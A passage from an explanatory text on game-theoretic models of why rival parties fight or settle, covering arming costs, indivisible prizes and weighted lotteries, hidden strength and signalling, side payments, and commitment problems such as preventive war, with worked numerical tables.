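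Chang and Luo also show that the extra guns can use up more resources than a war would destroy. Suppose again that each party has resources of 100 and m is 1, but that the damage grows with the cube of each party's guns and equals 10 when both have 40 guns. The table shows the result.

| | Guns each | Butter produced | Butter destroyed | Each party expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect to fight | 40 | 120 | 10 | 55 |
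| Both expect to settle | 46 | 108 | 0 | 54 |

Fighting leaves the parties slightly better off, because it destroys 10 units of butter while settling uses up 12 units in extra guns. If weapons did ten times as much damage, the parties would make fewer of them in either case and expect about 62 from fighting and 66 from settling. This agrees with Chang and Luo's general result that more destructive weapons make fighting less attractive compared with settling. They connect it to the economist Thomas Schelling's view that countries have successfully used nuclear weapons to gain influence rather than to fight.

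However, the case for fighting depends on timing. Once the parties in the table have made 40 guns each, they could split the 120 units of butter and get 60 each, instead of 55 from a fight. Chang and Luo rule this out by assuming that the parties choose their arms and decide whether to fight at the same time. If the parties could negotiate after arming, as in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, they would settle. But each would foresee this and make 46 guns, so both would end up with 54 units of butter. The prospect of a settlement can therefore encourage so much arming that both parties would have been better off expecting a war. This is consistent with Fearon's result, which takes the parties' strength as given.

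### Prizes that the parties cannot divide

Some prizes, such as a throne or a painting, can't usefully be divided. If one party must get the whole prize, there may be no possible division within the settlement range. With p at 0.7 and a cost of 10 each, party 1 would have to receive between 60 and 80 per cent of the prize, but it can only receive all or none.

Fearon accepts this as a logically possible explanation for war but doubts that it explains many. Most disputes involve several issues, so one party can give way on one in return for a concession on another. A party can also pay for what it wants. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

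If one party can't pay the other, they can take turns or draw lots. Fearon cites evidence that Mafia bosses avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families. Sotheby's and Christie's once played rock-paper-scissors to decide which auction house would sell $17.8 million worth of art.

The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The rivals could in principle have alternated as king, but probably nobody suggested it, because it would have broken too many conventions to be workable in Spain. Fearon also thinks that nationalism has made it harder for leaders to trade territory than it was in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. In both cases, the obstacle was political rather than inherent in the prize.

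Baliga and Sjöström cite Hassner's argument that in disputes over sacred places, each side may accept only complete victory. A payment or a draw might then be as unacceptable as dividing the place.

### Tossing a coin instead of fighting

*When Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2013) studies when rivals would let a coin toss decide who gets an indivisible prize. Before spending anything on arms, each party chooses whether to accept a binding toss of a fair coin. If both accept, the winner of the toss takes the prize. If either refuses, they compete under the ratio form with m at 1, and one party's effort is more effective than the other's. This difference in effectiveness has the same effect on their chances and spending as a difference in the price of equally good weapons.

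Both parties spend the same amount in equilibrium, p(1 − p)V. Party 1 can therefore expect

pV − p(1 − p)V = p²V.

In the earlier example where party 2 paid four times as much for each weapon, party 1 won 80 per cent of the time, so it could expect 0.8² × 100 = 64, and party 2 could expect 0.2² × 100 = 4.

A fair coin toss is worth V/2 to each party. The weaker party always prefers it, because it can expect at most V/4 from the contest. The stronger party refuses if p² is greater than 1/2, meaning p is above about 0.71, which happens when its rival pays more than about 2.4 times as much for each weapon. Both parties would therefore accept the coin toss only if they are fairly equal, a result Kimbrough and colleagues summarize as "parity promotes peace".

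This is because equal rivals waste more by competing than unequal ones. The two parties' total spending is 2p(1 − p)V, which is half the value of the prize when they are equally strong and 32 per cent of it when p is 0.8. A stronger party therefore saves less by avoiding the contest, and a fair coin also takes away its advantage.

The model also has an equilibrium in which both parties refuse the coin even though they are equal. If one refuses, the other gains nothing by accepting. Kimbrough and colleagues set this outcome aside because accepting never leaves an equal party worse off than refusing, and leaves it better off if the other also accepts.

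They suggest the model may help explain the history of the oracle at Delphi, which they treat as a kind of random device for settling disputes between Greek cities. By the third century BC, when Greece was more united, people mostly consulted the oracle about religious and personal matters. This fits the prediction that a dominant power has little reason to settle a dispute by coin toss, but a more united Greece would also have had fewer disputes between independent cities. The model applies more directly to arbitration, whose outcome is hard to predict. A party that would probably win a contest has little reason to accept an arbitrator who is equally likely to decide either way.

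### A weighted lottery

The stronger party's refusal does not make a fight unavoidable, because the parties could change the odds. Let q be party 1's chance of winning a lottery. Party 1 prefers the lottery to the contest if q is greater than p², and party 2 prefers it if 1 − q is greater than (1 − p)². Both therefore accept if

p² < q < 1 − (1 − p)².

The table applies this to a prize of 100.

| Stronger party's chance in the contest | Stronger party expects | Weaker party expects | Would both accept a fair coin? | Stronger party's chance in lotteries both prefer |
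|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | Yes | 25% to 75% |
| 60% | 36 | 16 | Yes | 36% to 84% |
| 80% | 64 | 4 | No | 64% to 96% |
| 95% | 90.25 | 0.25 | No | 90.25% to 99.75% |

Both parties always prefer a lottery with the same odds as the contest to the contest itself. Each keeps the same chance of winning and saves what it would have spent on arms. Kimbrough and colleagues note that in any costly conflict, there is some weighted coin that both parties would be better off flipping than fighting. Even an expensive procedure would be acceptable if it cost each party less than that party saved on arms.

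As in Fearon's model, an imbalance between the parties shifts the range of settlements both prefer but doesn't eliminate it. Here it also narrows the range, because unequal parties spend less on the contest and so save less by settling.

The parties must also agree to the lottery before they arm. If they have already bought their weapons and open fighting has no further cost, only a lottery with the same odds as the fight leaves neither party worse off than fighting. If they expect the lottery's odds to follow the balance of weapons, each will arm to improve its odds, and they will lose the saving that made the lottery attractive, just as they did when they divided the butter by their chances of winning.

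Disagreement about p could prevent a weighted lottery, and the stronger party may have private information about its strength that its rival has no reason to believe. Concern for fairness could also prevent one, since a weaker party might find it humiliating to accept a one-in-five chance, even if fighting would leave it worse off. But fairness may also help parties avoid conflict. Kimbrough and colleagues chose a fair coin for their experiment partly because it is easy to understand and fits the norm of equal treatment, and it reduced conflict even between very unequal parties, contrary to the theory.

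The most serious difficulty is that the loser of a lottery has nothing left to lose by fighting, whereas a party that has accepted 60 per cent of a divisible prize does. In the 80 per cent example, the stronger party could expect 64 from a contest after losing the draw, and even the weaker party could expect 4. Either would therefore want to fight unless something bound it to the result. Powell therefore concludes that an indivisible prize is really a commitment problem. The parties can find a lottery that both prefer to war, but they may have no way to make the loser accept the outcome.

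## Checking whether the parties can find the settlement

The settlement range depends on each party's chance of winning, and a party often knows things about its own strength that its rival doesn't. The rival then has to make offers without knowing what the party will accept. Baliga and Sjöström describe this as a trade-off between risk and reward. A tougher offer gains more if the other side accepts it, but makes a fight more likely.

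### Why a party may knowingly risk war

Suppose party 1 can make one offer, and party 2 must either accept it or fight. A fight costs each of them 10. Party 2 knows whether it is strong, with a 50 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 30 per cent chance. Party 1 knows only that the two are equally likely.

If the prize is V, a strong party 2 expects 0.5V − 10 from fighting and a weak one expects 0.3V − 10. Party 1 therefore has two sensible offers. The cautious offer gives party 2 0.5V − 10, which either type accepts, and party 1 keeps 0.5V + 10. The greedy offer gives party 2 only 0.3V − 10. A weak party 2 accepts, leaving party 1 with 0.7V + 10, but a strong one fights, leaving party 1 with an expected 0.5V − 10. Party 1's payoffs in these two cases average 0.6V.

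| Prize | Party 1 expects from the cautious offer | Party 1 expects from the greedy offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 30 | 0% |
| 100 | 60 | 60 | 0% or 50% |
| 200 | 110 | 120 | 50% |

With a prize of 200, party 1 makes the greedy offer even though it knows that war will follow half the time. Its estimate of its rival's strength is correct on average, and it would still prefer a settlement to a war with either type. The cost of fighting was enough to keep the peace when the prize was 50, but it no longer is.

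More generally, let h be the probability that party 2 is strong, and let p_S and p_W be its chances of winning when strong and when weak. The greedy offer pays if

(1 − h)(p_S − p_W)V > h(c₁ + c₂).

The left side is what party 1 saves by offering less to a weak rival, and the right side is what it loses by fighting a strong one. If party 2 were strong with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, party 1 would do better making the cautious offer for any prize up to 400.

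In Fearon's fait accompli model, the risk of war also rises with the amount of territory one state seizes. Baliga and Sjöström quote the historian Geoffrey Blainey on rulers who seized land this way, including Frederick the Great, who invaded Silesia in 1740. Blainey thinks they expected little or no war, but hard fighting followed. These cases fit the model, although it is hard to tell afterward whether a ruler took a calculated risk or made a mistake.

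### When no procedure can guarantee peace

Some of this risk comes from letting party 1 make a final offer. Suppose instead that both parties know each has an even chance of winning a prize of 200, but party 1 doesn't know whether party 2's cost of fighting is 10 or 50, which are equally likely. Party 1 again expects 110 from a cautious offer and 120 from a greedy one, so it makes the greedy offer and risks war. A mediator could prevent the war by proposing to divide the prize according to the parties' known chances of winning, which here gives each party 100.

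Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with because it also affects what party 1 can expect from fighting. In the original example with a prize of 400, a strong party 2 expects 190 from war. Party 1, not knowing whom it faces, expects 0.6 × 400 − 10 = 230. Together they want 420, so no fixed division satisfies both. Baliga and Sjöström show that this problem rules out every procedure that guarantees peace if

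(1 − h)(p_S − p_W)V > c₁ + c₂.

In the example, this happens when the prize is above 200. The table compares the lowest chance of war any procedure could achieve with the chance under a single final offer.

| Prize | Lowest possible chance of war | Chance with a final offer from party 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0% | 50% |
| 300 | 25% | 50% |
| 400 | 33% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 50% |

The best procedure makes a party that claims to be strong accept a risk of war. With a prize of 400, party 2 can admit to being weak and receive about 137 for certain. If it claims to be strong, it receives 190 a third of the time, and otherwise the parties fight. A weak party 2 expects only 110 from fighting, so bluffing gives it about 137 on average, no more than admitting weakness. A strong party 2 expects 190 whether it settles or fights. War therefore happens two-thirds of the time when party 2 is strong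 and never when it is weak.

This arrangement needs someone to enforce it. Once party 2 has admitted that it is weak, party 1 can expect 270 from attacking, compared with 263 from the settlement. Baliga and Sjöström report that Hörner, Morelli and Squintani found a way for a mediator to deal with this kind of problem. The mediator hears from each side in private and recommends terms that conceal part of what each said, so neither can use the other's admissions to decide when to attack.

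### Why talking does not settle the matter

Uncertainty about a rival's strength cannot fully explain a war, because the parties could tell each other how strong they are. Fearon argues that an explanation must also show what stops them from doing so. He says each side has a reason to mislead the other.

With a prize of 200, a weak party 2 would get 50 if party 1 knew it was weak and 90 if party 1 believed it was strong. It therefore claims to be strong, just as a strong party would, so party 1 learns nothing from the claim. Game Theory 101's *How does incomplete information cause war?* gives the same explanation for why words alone convey no information in such a dispute.

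A party may also gain by hiding its willingness to fight. Fearon cites the historian Luigi Albertini's view that in late July 1914 the German chancellor tried to convince Britain that Berlin was working to prevent a war. If war came anyway, Britain might then blame Russia and stay neutral.

Fearon notes that talk can work in some other kinds of bargaining, and that parties who expect repeated, similar disputes may protect a reputation for honesty. Neither helps in a single dispute where every party wants to look strong to its rival.

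### What signals can do

A costly signal is an action that a party would be less willing to take if its claim were false. A high cost alone does not make a signal credible. In the example with a prize of 200, a weak party 2 would pay up to 40 to pass for a strong one. A strong party 2 would pay nothing to prove its strength, because party 1 would then offer exactly the 90 that party 2 can already expect from fighting. If the parties could split the savings from peace equally, proving its strength would be worth 10 to a strong party 2, which is still less than a successful bluff would be worth to a weak one.

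A useful signal must therefore be worse for a weak party to send than for a strong one. A difficult military exercise might qualify, since a weak army could fail at it in public. Willingness to risk war also qualifies, because war is worse for a weak party. Fearon's work on international crises emphasizes audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home if they make a public threat and then back down. Such a threat is more credible than a private one, but it also makes war harder for the leader to avoid if the rival refuses to give way.

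### Why a party may refuse inspection

If the prize were 200 and party 1 could inspect party 2's forces before making its offer, it would offer 90 to a strong party 2 and 50 to a weak one. There would be no war, and party 1 would expect 130 instead of 120. Party 2 would gain nothing from the inspection, whether it was strong or weak. With a prize of 50, inspection would hurt a weak party 2, which would receive 5 instead of the 15 in the cautious offer.

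Imperfect inspection can cause a war that would not have happened without it. With a prize of 80 and no inspection, party 1 makes the cautious offer, which leaves it with 50, because the greedy offer would leave it with an expected 48. Peace is then certain. Suppose instead that a spy identifies party 2's type correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the spy reports that party 2 is weak, the greedy offer has an expected value of 58.8 to party 1, so party 1 makes it. War follows if the spy has mistaken a strong party 2 for a weak one, which happens 10 per cent of the time. Party 1 is still better off on average with the spy.

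Revealing a capability can also destroy it. A party might have a 50 per cent chance of winning that depends on a secret plan and would fall to 30 per cent if the enemy learned it. If the party revealed the plan to prove its strength, it could then demand only 50 from a prize of 200. Baliga and Sjöström cite Barbara Walter's example of a rebel group that could show its strength by revealing who funds it. The government could then cut off the money.

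The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5 may be a case of this kind. Many Russians thought little of the Japanese army. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, suggests that Japanese secrecy may have been one reason. Britain, Japan's new ally, had a better idea of what Japan could do. But Japan's own leaders were not sure of victory, so it is unclear whether more openness would have led to a deal.

Secrecy can help keep the peace. A country that reveals it has no weapons invites attack, while one that reveals a large arsenal may frighten its neighbours into attacking first. In earlier work, Baliga and Sjöström found that a country may avoid both dangers by refusing inspection, since its enemies must then consider that it might be armed.

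### When both sides hide their strength

Bester and Wärneryd (2006), in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, study two risk-neutral parties who each know their own strength but not the other's. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize. They look for arrangements in which neither party gains by acting as if its strength were different, and neither would do better by fighting from the start. Every kind of bargaining must meet both conditions, so if no peaceful arrangement meets them, no kind of bargaining can guarantee peace.

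They find that a peaceful arrangement exists only if

d ≥ 1 − 1/(P₁ + P₂),

where P₁ and P₂ are the chances of winning that each party would expect against an unknown rival if it were as strong as it could possibly be. Suppose each party is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a strong party beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time. A strong party then expects to win 65 per cent of the time, so war must destroy at least 23 per cent of the prize for peace to be certain. As in the attack test, the size of the prize doesn't matter when the loss is a fraction of it.

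Peace is harder to guarantee when the parties are likely to be weak, because a strong party is then more confident of meeting a weak opponent. If each party is weak with probability 0.8, peace is guaranteed only if war would destroy at least 32 per cent of the prize. Bester and Wärneryd compare this to the Roman writer Vegetius's advice that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. But their model takes the parties' strength as given, so it leaves out the resources spent on preparing.

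In another example, each party has one of four equally likely levels of strength. The table shows the chance of war under the arrangement that minimizes it.

| War destroys | Lowest possible chance of war |
|---|---|
| 29% or more | 0% |
| 27% | 11% |
| 25% | 21% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 10% | 83% |

Stronger parties do not always fight more in this example. When war destroys 20 per cent, a party with the second-lowest strength never fights the weakest rival, always fights a rival of equal strength, and fights the strongest rival 35 per cent of the time.

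Actual negotiations can do much worse than the best arrangement. In a similar model by Baliga and Sjöström, each party's strength can take any value in a range, and each must choose between attacking and keeping its half of the prize. Suppose the prize is 100, a fight costs each party 5, and the strongest possible party would beat the weakest 90 per cent of the time. In the symmetric equilibrium, all but the weakest quarter of parties attack, so war breaks out about 94 per cent of the time. No procedure could reduce the chance of war below 37.5 per cent.

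Many parties attack because waiting matters only if the rival also waits, and a rival that waits is probably weak. Baliga and Sjöström use this to explain Blainey's observation that leaders often become gloomier just before a war. Leaders who learn that the enemy also wants to fight have evidence that the enemy is strong. Some would then prefer peace, but saying so would reveal their weakness.

The two studies differ on whether equal strength makes war more likely. Bester and Wärneryd say their results support Blainey's view that war is less likely when one side is much stronger. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the risk of war depends on how uncertain the balance of power is, so two parties who know they are nearly equal can easily agree on a nearly even split.

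### Paying a rival to withdraw

The parties may instead know each other's strength but not how much the other wants the prize. Lu, Lu and Riis (2026) study this case in *Peace Through Side Payments*. Party 1 can either offer party 2 a payment to withdraw or ask for a payment to withdraw itself. Party 2 can only accept or refuse. If they reach no deal, they compete in an all-pay auction, where even the loser pays its bid.

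When party 1 offers the payment, many amounts can lead to certain peace in equilibrium under some conditions. Lu and colleagues call peace secure if it would survive whatever beliefs and reasonable replies might follow an unexpected proposal, and they find that this peace is never secure. A party 1 that values the prize highly could always be tempted to offer slightly less. It would save money if party 2 accepted, and it could still profit from the auction if party 2 refused.

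Party 1's offer also cannot reveal its valuation by rising smoothly with it, because party 1 would prefer to make the offer of someone who values the prize slightly less. It would then pay less if party 2 accepted and face less competition if party 2 refused.

When party 1 requests a payment, peace can be secure only if the amount equals the lowest value that party 2 could place on the prize. If that value is 60, party 1 asks for 60. A lower request would bring in less than party 2 is willing to pay, and party 2 might refuse a higher one. For the peace to be secure, a party 2 that values the prize at 60 must also have nothing to gain by refusing, and the gap between party 1's highest and lowest possible valuations must be no more than 60. Otherwise, a party 1 with a high valuation could make a request that party 2 would refuse, let party 2 mistake it for a weak competitor, and win the auction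 with a low bid.

In a related model by Charles Zheng, a neutral mediator can do better than a party making its own proposal, because the party always has a reason to keep the savings from peace and the mediator has none. Under suitable conditions, many proposals can secure peace in this model.

### When strength changes after the offer

Uncertainty can lead to war even if both parties have the same information. In *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor 2024), a government offers rebels a share of the country's resources, and a random shock then makes the rebels stronger or weaker. Both sides see the shock before deciding whether to accept the division or fight. Taylor uses the difference form for their chances of winning and assumes that war destroys a fixed fraction of the resources.

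An offer guarantees peace only if neither side would fight after its most favourable shock. Suppose the two sides start out equally strong and war destroys 30 per cent of the resources. Such an offer then exists only if no shock can raise either side's chance of winning above about 71 per cent.

Even when a guarantee is possible, the government may not want to pay for it. The table applies Taylor's formulas to rebels who would win 12 per cent of the time without a shock, in a country where war destroys 20 per cent. All shocks within the range are equally likely.

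| Rebels' chance of winning after the shock | Share offered to the rebels | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 8% to 18% | 14.6% | 0% |
| 6% to 22% | 17.5% | 0% |
| 5% to 27% | 15.7% | 21% |

At first, more uncertainty helps the rebels, because the government offers enough to satisfy them even after their best shock. Beyond a certain point that offer becomes too large, so the government offers less and accepts that strong rebels will fight. In the last row, guaranteeing peace would require giving the rebels 21.5 per cent.

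Taylor concludes that governments guarantee peace when uncertainty is low and risk war when it is high. The choice also depends on the balance of power. If the two sides were equally strong and war destroyed 30 per cent, the same formulas imply that the government would guarantee peace whenever it could. Rebels might resist monitoring because, in the model, moderate uncertainty about their strength gets them a better offer.

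### When better information makes peace less likely

A party may also be unsure how much it would gain by winning. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models two parties that escalate a confrontation until one concedes or a disaster strikes at a level neither can predict. A party that concedes gets 1, and its rival gets 1 plus the benefit of prevailing. Both get nothing if disaster comes first. Each party has a private estimate of its own benefit, and the two benefits are unrelated.

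Sorokin and Winter prove that if the parties start with equally good information, improving both estimates makes peace more likely and leaves both parties better off on average. The table shows the probability that someone concedes before disaster when each benefit is equally likely to take any value from zero to a maximum.

| Largest possible benefit | Neither party knows its benefit | Each party knows its own benefit |
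|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 87% |
| 2 | 67% | 79% |
| 10 | 29% | 53% |

A party that learns it has little to gain concedes sooner, while one that learns it has a lot to gain holds out longer. The first effect is stronger because the confrontation ends as soon as either party concedes. Larger benefits, by contrast, make disaster more likely, as the table also shows. How quickly escalation leads to disaster doesn't affect the chance of peace, because the parties adjust how far they escalate.

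If the parties start out equally informed, a small improvement in only one party's information still makes peace more likely, though only half as much as improving both parties' information would. If they start out unequally informed, improving one party's information can make peace less likely. In one example, both benefits range from zero to 1, party 2 knows its own benefit exactly, and party 1 knows little except that its benefit is probably close to one half. Peace is then almost certain, because party 1 usually concedes very early. If party 1 also learned its exact benefit, the probability of peace would fall to 87 per cent.

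Sorokin and Winter could not determine whether a large improvement for one party can ever make peace less likely when the parties start with equal information. Their computer searches found no such case. Their results also do not apply to inspections or spying, because each party in the model learns only about its own benefit.

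## Checking whether a settlement will be kept

Even when two parties have found terms that both prefer to fighting, they face a commitment problem if one of them would later do better by breaking the agreement. This can happen as soon as one party pays the other to stay at peace, because the payment may make the recipient stronger.

### Payments that strengthen the attacker

Take again a rich party with 80 and a poor party with 20. If m is 2 and war costs each party 5, the rich party wins 94.1 per cent of the time and expects 89.1 from attacking. A payment of 9.1 would give it the same amount without a war. But once it held 89.1, it would win 98.5 per cent of the time and expect 93.5 from an attack, so it would take the payment and attack anyway.

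A payment of about 14.7 from the poor party to the rich party would keep the peace. It leaves the poor party with 5.3, so little that the rich party's gain from an attack no longer exceeds the cost of 5. The poor party accepts because it expects only 0.9 from a war. Nobody has to enforce this agreement, since the rich party has no reason to attack after receiving the payment.

If war costs each party only 1, the rich party will attack unless the poor one has about 1 left. The poor party expects 4.9 from a war, so it would rather fight than pay enough to be left with 1. The parties switch from settling to fighting when the cost of war falls below about 2.9. Even then, some smaller payments would leave both parties better off than war. With a cost of 1, any payment between 13.1 and 15.1 would do so, but the rich party can't commit to not attacking after it is paid.

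Between more equal parties, a small payment from the poor party to the rich one can make an attack more tempting. If the holdings are 60 and 40 and war costs each party 5, the rich party gains 4.2 by attacking. After receiving a payment of 4.2, it would gain 7.1 by attacking. It would continue to gain from an attack until the poor party had only 5.3 left. The poor party expects 25.8 from a war, so it would rather fight than give up that much.

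A rich party has the same difficulty with a poor attacker when m is 0.5. If they hold 80 and 20 and war costs each of them 5, the poor party remains a threat until it holds about 40. That would leave the rich party with 60, less than the 61.7 it expects from war. It will buy a lasting peace only if war costs each party more than about 5.5.

All of this depends on whether the payment makes the recipient stronger. If the rich attacker in the first example received something that added nothing to its army, its chance of winning would stay at 94.1 per cent and 9.1 would be enough. Territory, however, often does strengthen the recipient. Powell cites Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967, where whoever held the disputed land would also be stronger in any later dispute.

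### Buying peace without a contract

Rulers have often paid enemies for peace even though no court could enforce the agreement. Beviá and Corchón (2009), in *Peace agreements without commitment*, cite the 5,000 pounds of gold and 30,000 pounds of silver that persuaded Alaric to lift his siege of Rome in 409, though he sacked the city the following year. In 541 the Persians promised the Byzantine emperor Justinian not to attack for five years in return for 5,000 pounds of gold. In Spain, Christian kingdoms paid tribute to Moorish ones in the ninth century and collected it from them in the eleventh.

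Beviá and Corchón ask when such payments can work if neither side can make a binding promise. In their game, either party may first make a payment. Each then decides whether to declare war, and one declaration is enough to start it. If there is a war, each party chooses how much of its resources to commit. War uses up a fraction u of those resources, and the winner takes everything the two parties have left.

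The attack test assumed that both parties would fight with all they had, so neither attacked when m was 1. In this game a rich party may hold back some of its resources, which can give a poor rival a reason to attack even when m is 1. The table applies the game's formulas to holdings of 90 and 10.

| War uses up | Rich party commits | Poor party wins | Poor party expects from war | Smallest payment that keeps the peace |
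|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 10% | 9.0 | None needed |
| 20% | 61 | 14% | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 35 | 22% | 17.4 | 12.2 |
| 100% | 22 | 32% | 21.6 | 15.0 |

Here a more wasteful war makes the poor party more willing to attack. The rich party commits less when it will recover less, so its rival has a better chance of winning. Beviá and Corchón prove that the poor party attacks if its share of the total is below

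u/(1 + u)².

The smallest payment that prevents war raises the poor party exactly to that share. In the last row the share is one quarter, so the rich party pays 15 and keeps 75. If it had fought, it would have expected to end up with about 47.

Their main theorem for this case is that some payment keeps the peace and leaves both parties better off unless the poor party's share is below a critical level, which depends on u but is never above 2.9 per cent. Suppose the holdings are 99 and 1, and war uses up everything the parties commit. To keep the peace, the rich party would have to pay 24, which would leave it with 75. It can beat such a poor opponent by committing little, so it expects 81 from war and prefers to fight.

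To roughly gauge how much payments help, Beviá and Corchón treat every value of u and every share up to one half as equally likely. War then breaks out in about 39 per cent of cases without payments and in 5 per cent with them. These figures describe the model's range of assumptions and are not estimates for real disputes.

When m is not 1 and war uses up almost nothing, no payment can prevent war. The poor party attacks if m is below 1, and the rich party attacks if m is above 1, as in the examples with 80 and 20. Either way, a payment large enough to satisfy the attacker would leave the other party worse off than war would. But when m is below 1 and war is wasteful enough that neither party commits all it has, the rich party can always prevent war with a payment.

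Who pays depends on who wants to attack, which depends partly on military skill. Suppose m is 1, the holdings are 60 and 40, and each unit that the rich party commits counts as two. If both parties commit everything, the rich one wins 75 per cent of the time. With 15 per cent of the resources lost in the war, it expects to end up with 63.8, so it attacks. A payment of 10 from the poor party would keep the peace and leave the poor party with 30, more than the 21 it expects from fighting. If the war used up only 10 per cent, the necessary payment would be 20, and the poor party would rather fight.

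A party that is better at fighting doesn't always attack. When war is so wasteful that neither side commits everything it has, a richer party with superior skill expects less than half of the total from fighting, and it already holds more than half.

Beviá and Corchón assume that no one can win by surprise. If one party could secretly raise an army and win at no cost, it would attack no matter how much the settlement gave it. They also find that adding a second period to the model doesn't change which disputes end in war. But the parties in their model raise armies only after somebody declares war, so peaceful neighbours spend nothing on defence. If they had to stay armed during peace, getting rid of a rival would save money for years.

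### War as an investment

Garfinkel and Skaperdas build that saving into a two-period model with the same prize available in each period. In each period the parties arm, then either divide the prize or fight. If they fight in the first period, the war destroys a fraction d of each prize. The loser disappears, and the winner takes what remains of both prizes without needing to arm again.

The table shows what each of two equal parties can expect if each prize is 100, m is 1, and both value the second period as much as the first. If they settle, they split the surplus. The figures leave out first-period arms, which the parties have already bought when they choose between war and peace.

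| War destroys | Second-period arms each, if they settled before | Each expects from settling | Each expects from war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5 | 77.5 | 90 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 30% | 17.5 | 82.5 | 70 |

In the first row, a settlement gives each party 50 now and 27.5 later (50 minus 22.5). War gives each an even chance of winning two prizes of 90 each. Together the parties expect 180 from fighting and only 155 from settling, so no division of the first prize can prevent the war. A treaty banning arms in the second period would save more than war does, but nobody can enforce it.

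How much the parties care about the future depends on their discount factor, δ. A party with a discount factor of 0.9 values 100 in the next period as much as 90 today. Rearranged, Garfinkel and Skaperdas's condition says that equal parties go to war if

d < δm / (2 + 2δ + δm).

When m is 1, the limit is 20 per cent if δ is 1 and about 14 per cent if δ is 0.5. The limit rises with m, because more decisive contests make armed peace more expensive.

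With a longer future, the savings from removing a rival can justify a much more destructive war. Suppose the parties dispute a prize of 100 in every period without end. Under armed peace, each receives half of the prize and spends 25 on arms. A war removes the loser for good and destroys a fraction d of the current prize only. The current period's arms are already paid for, so peace is worth

50 + 25δ/(1 − δ)

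to each party, and war is worth

50(1 − d) + 50δ/(1 − δ).

War is therefore better for both if

δ > 2d / (1 + 2d).

If war destroys half of the current prize, each party prefers war to armed peace when the discount factor is above 1/2. If war destroys the entire current prize, the threshold rises only to 2/3. In that second case, with a discount factor of 0.9, war is worth 450 to each party and armed peace is worth 275.

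Fixing the amount at 25 simplifies the calculation. In a full model, arming would adjust, and peace would require less of it as war became more destructive, as in the two-period table. The result also depends on the level of spending. If each party needed to spend only 2 per period to protect its half, a war that destroyed one whole prize would be worthwhile only at a discount factor above 0.96.

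Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, lets arming respond in a model without a final period. War permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize, and m is 1. The parties fight if

d < δ / (2 − δ).

At a discount factor of 0.5, war is worth more to each party than armed peace if it destroys less than one third of the prize. With a prize of 100, if war destroys 20 per cent, each party spends 40 per period on arms under armed peace, and war is worth 80 to each while peace is worth 60. If war destroys 40 per cent, each spends 30 per period, and peace is worth 70 while war is worth 60.

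For very patient parties, Skaperdas's formula gives implausibly high arms spending. At a discount factor of 0.9, with half the prize lost in a war, each party would spend 125 in every period to bargain over a prize of 100. Countries that devote a few per cent of their output to defence spend far less. The formula gives such high amounts because arms last for only one period, but each round of bargaining takes place under the threat of a war over the prize in that period and all later ones. The model therefore gives a good reason why a long future can favour war, but a poor estimate of how often it does.

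Skaperdas applies the argument to the end of the Second World War, when the Allies wanted to crush Germany and Japan so thoroughly that neither could return as a threat. He also suggests that a firm may refuse to settle a lawsuit because winning in court will discourage later claims, and that a union may strike to set a pattern for its industry.

Long wars provide indirect evidence that commitment problems cause conflict. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell reports Fearon's finding that a quarter of civil wars last at least ten years and a tenth last more than twenty-five. After a few years, both sides usually know each other's strength and determination fairly well, so hidden information doesn't convincingly explain why they keep fighting. But Powell describes the move toward commitment problems as a research bet, since theorists have also built models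 in which hidden information causes long delays in reaching a settlement.

### When a long future favours restraint

A well-known argument from repeated games leads to the opposite conclusion. Parties that will meet again can punish each other for breaking an agreement, and the threat is more effective if they care about the future.

For example, suppose the two parties have disarmed and each receives 50 per period. Under the ratio form, a party that buys a few weapons can take almost the whole prize of 100 once. If its rival then arms permanently, both return to armed peace, which is worth 25 per period to each. The party keeps its promise if

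50/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 25δ/(1 − δ),

which requires a discount factor of at least 2/3. At 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 500 and breaking it is worth 325.

If the party can instead use its brief advantage to remove its rival for good, breaking the agreement gives it 100 in every period, which is worth 1,000 at the same discount factor. The rival is no longer there to carry out the future punishment that made cheating unprofitable.

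The two arguments therefore differ mainly in their assumptions about what happens to the loser. A long future makes restraint easier to sustain if a defeated party can recover and retaliate, but it makes victory more valuable if a single victory settles the matter permanently. Many wars fall between these cases and leave the loser weaker but still able to fight.

The possibility of punishment also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Game theory results called folk theorems show that patient players can sustain many different outcomes, including wasteful ones. Skaperdas thinks the more cooperative outcomes require trust and established ways of communicating, which enemies often lack. Each side has to know what counts as a violation, notice it in time and believe that the other will return to peace after the punishment ends.

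A middle possibility is that the parties avoid war but arm more heavily because the future matters to them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite studies by Powell and by Skaperdas and Syropoulos in which a longer future could increase the incentive to arm. Experimenters can test these predictions more easily than historians, because they can change the chance that a game continues while keeping everything else the same.

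### A rival that is growing stronger

In the examples of war as an investment, the two sides were equally strong and would have remained so. A different commitment problem arises when one party expects to become weaker. It may attack now, while it still has a good chance of winning, even if its rival would like to promise never to abuse its future strength. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer such a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

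Suppose there is again a prize of 100 in every period and the discount factor is 0.9, so the series of prizes is worth 1,000 today. A war would destroy a tenth of it, including the current prize, and leave 900 for the winner. Party 1 would have a 70 per cent chance of winning if it fought now, but only a 30 per cent chance from the next period onward. Party 2 makes all the offers.

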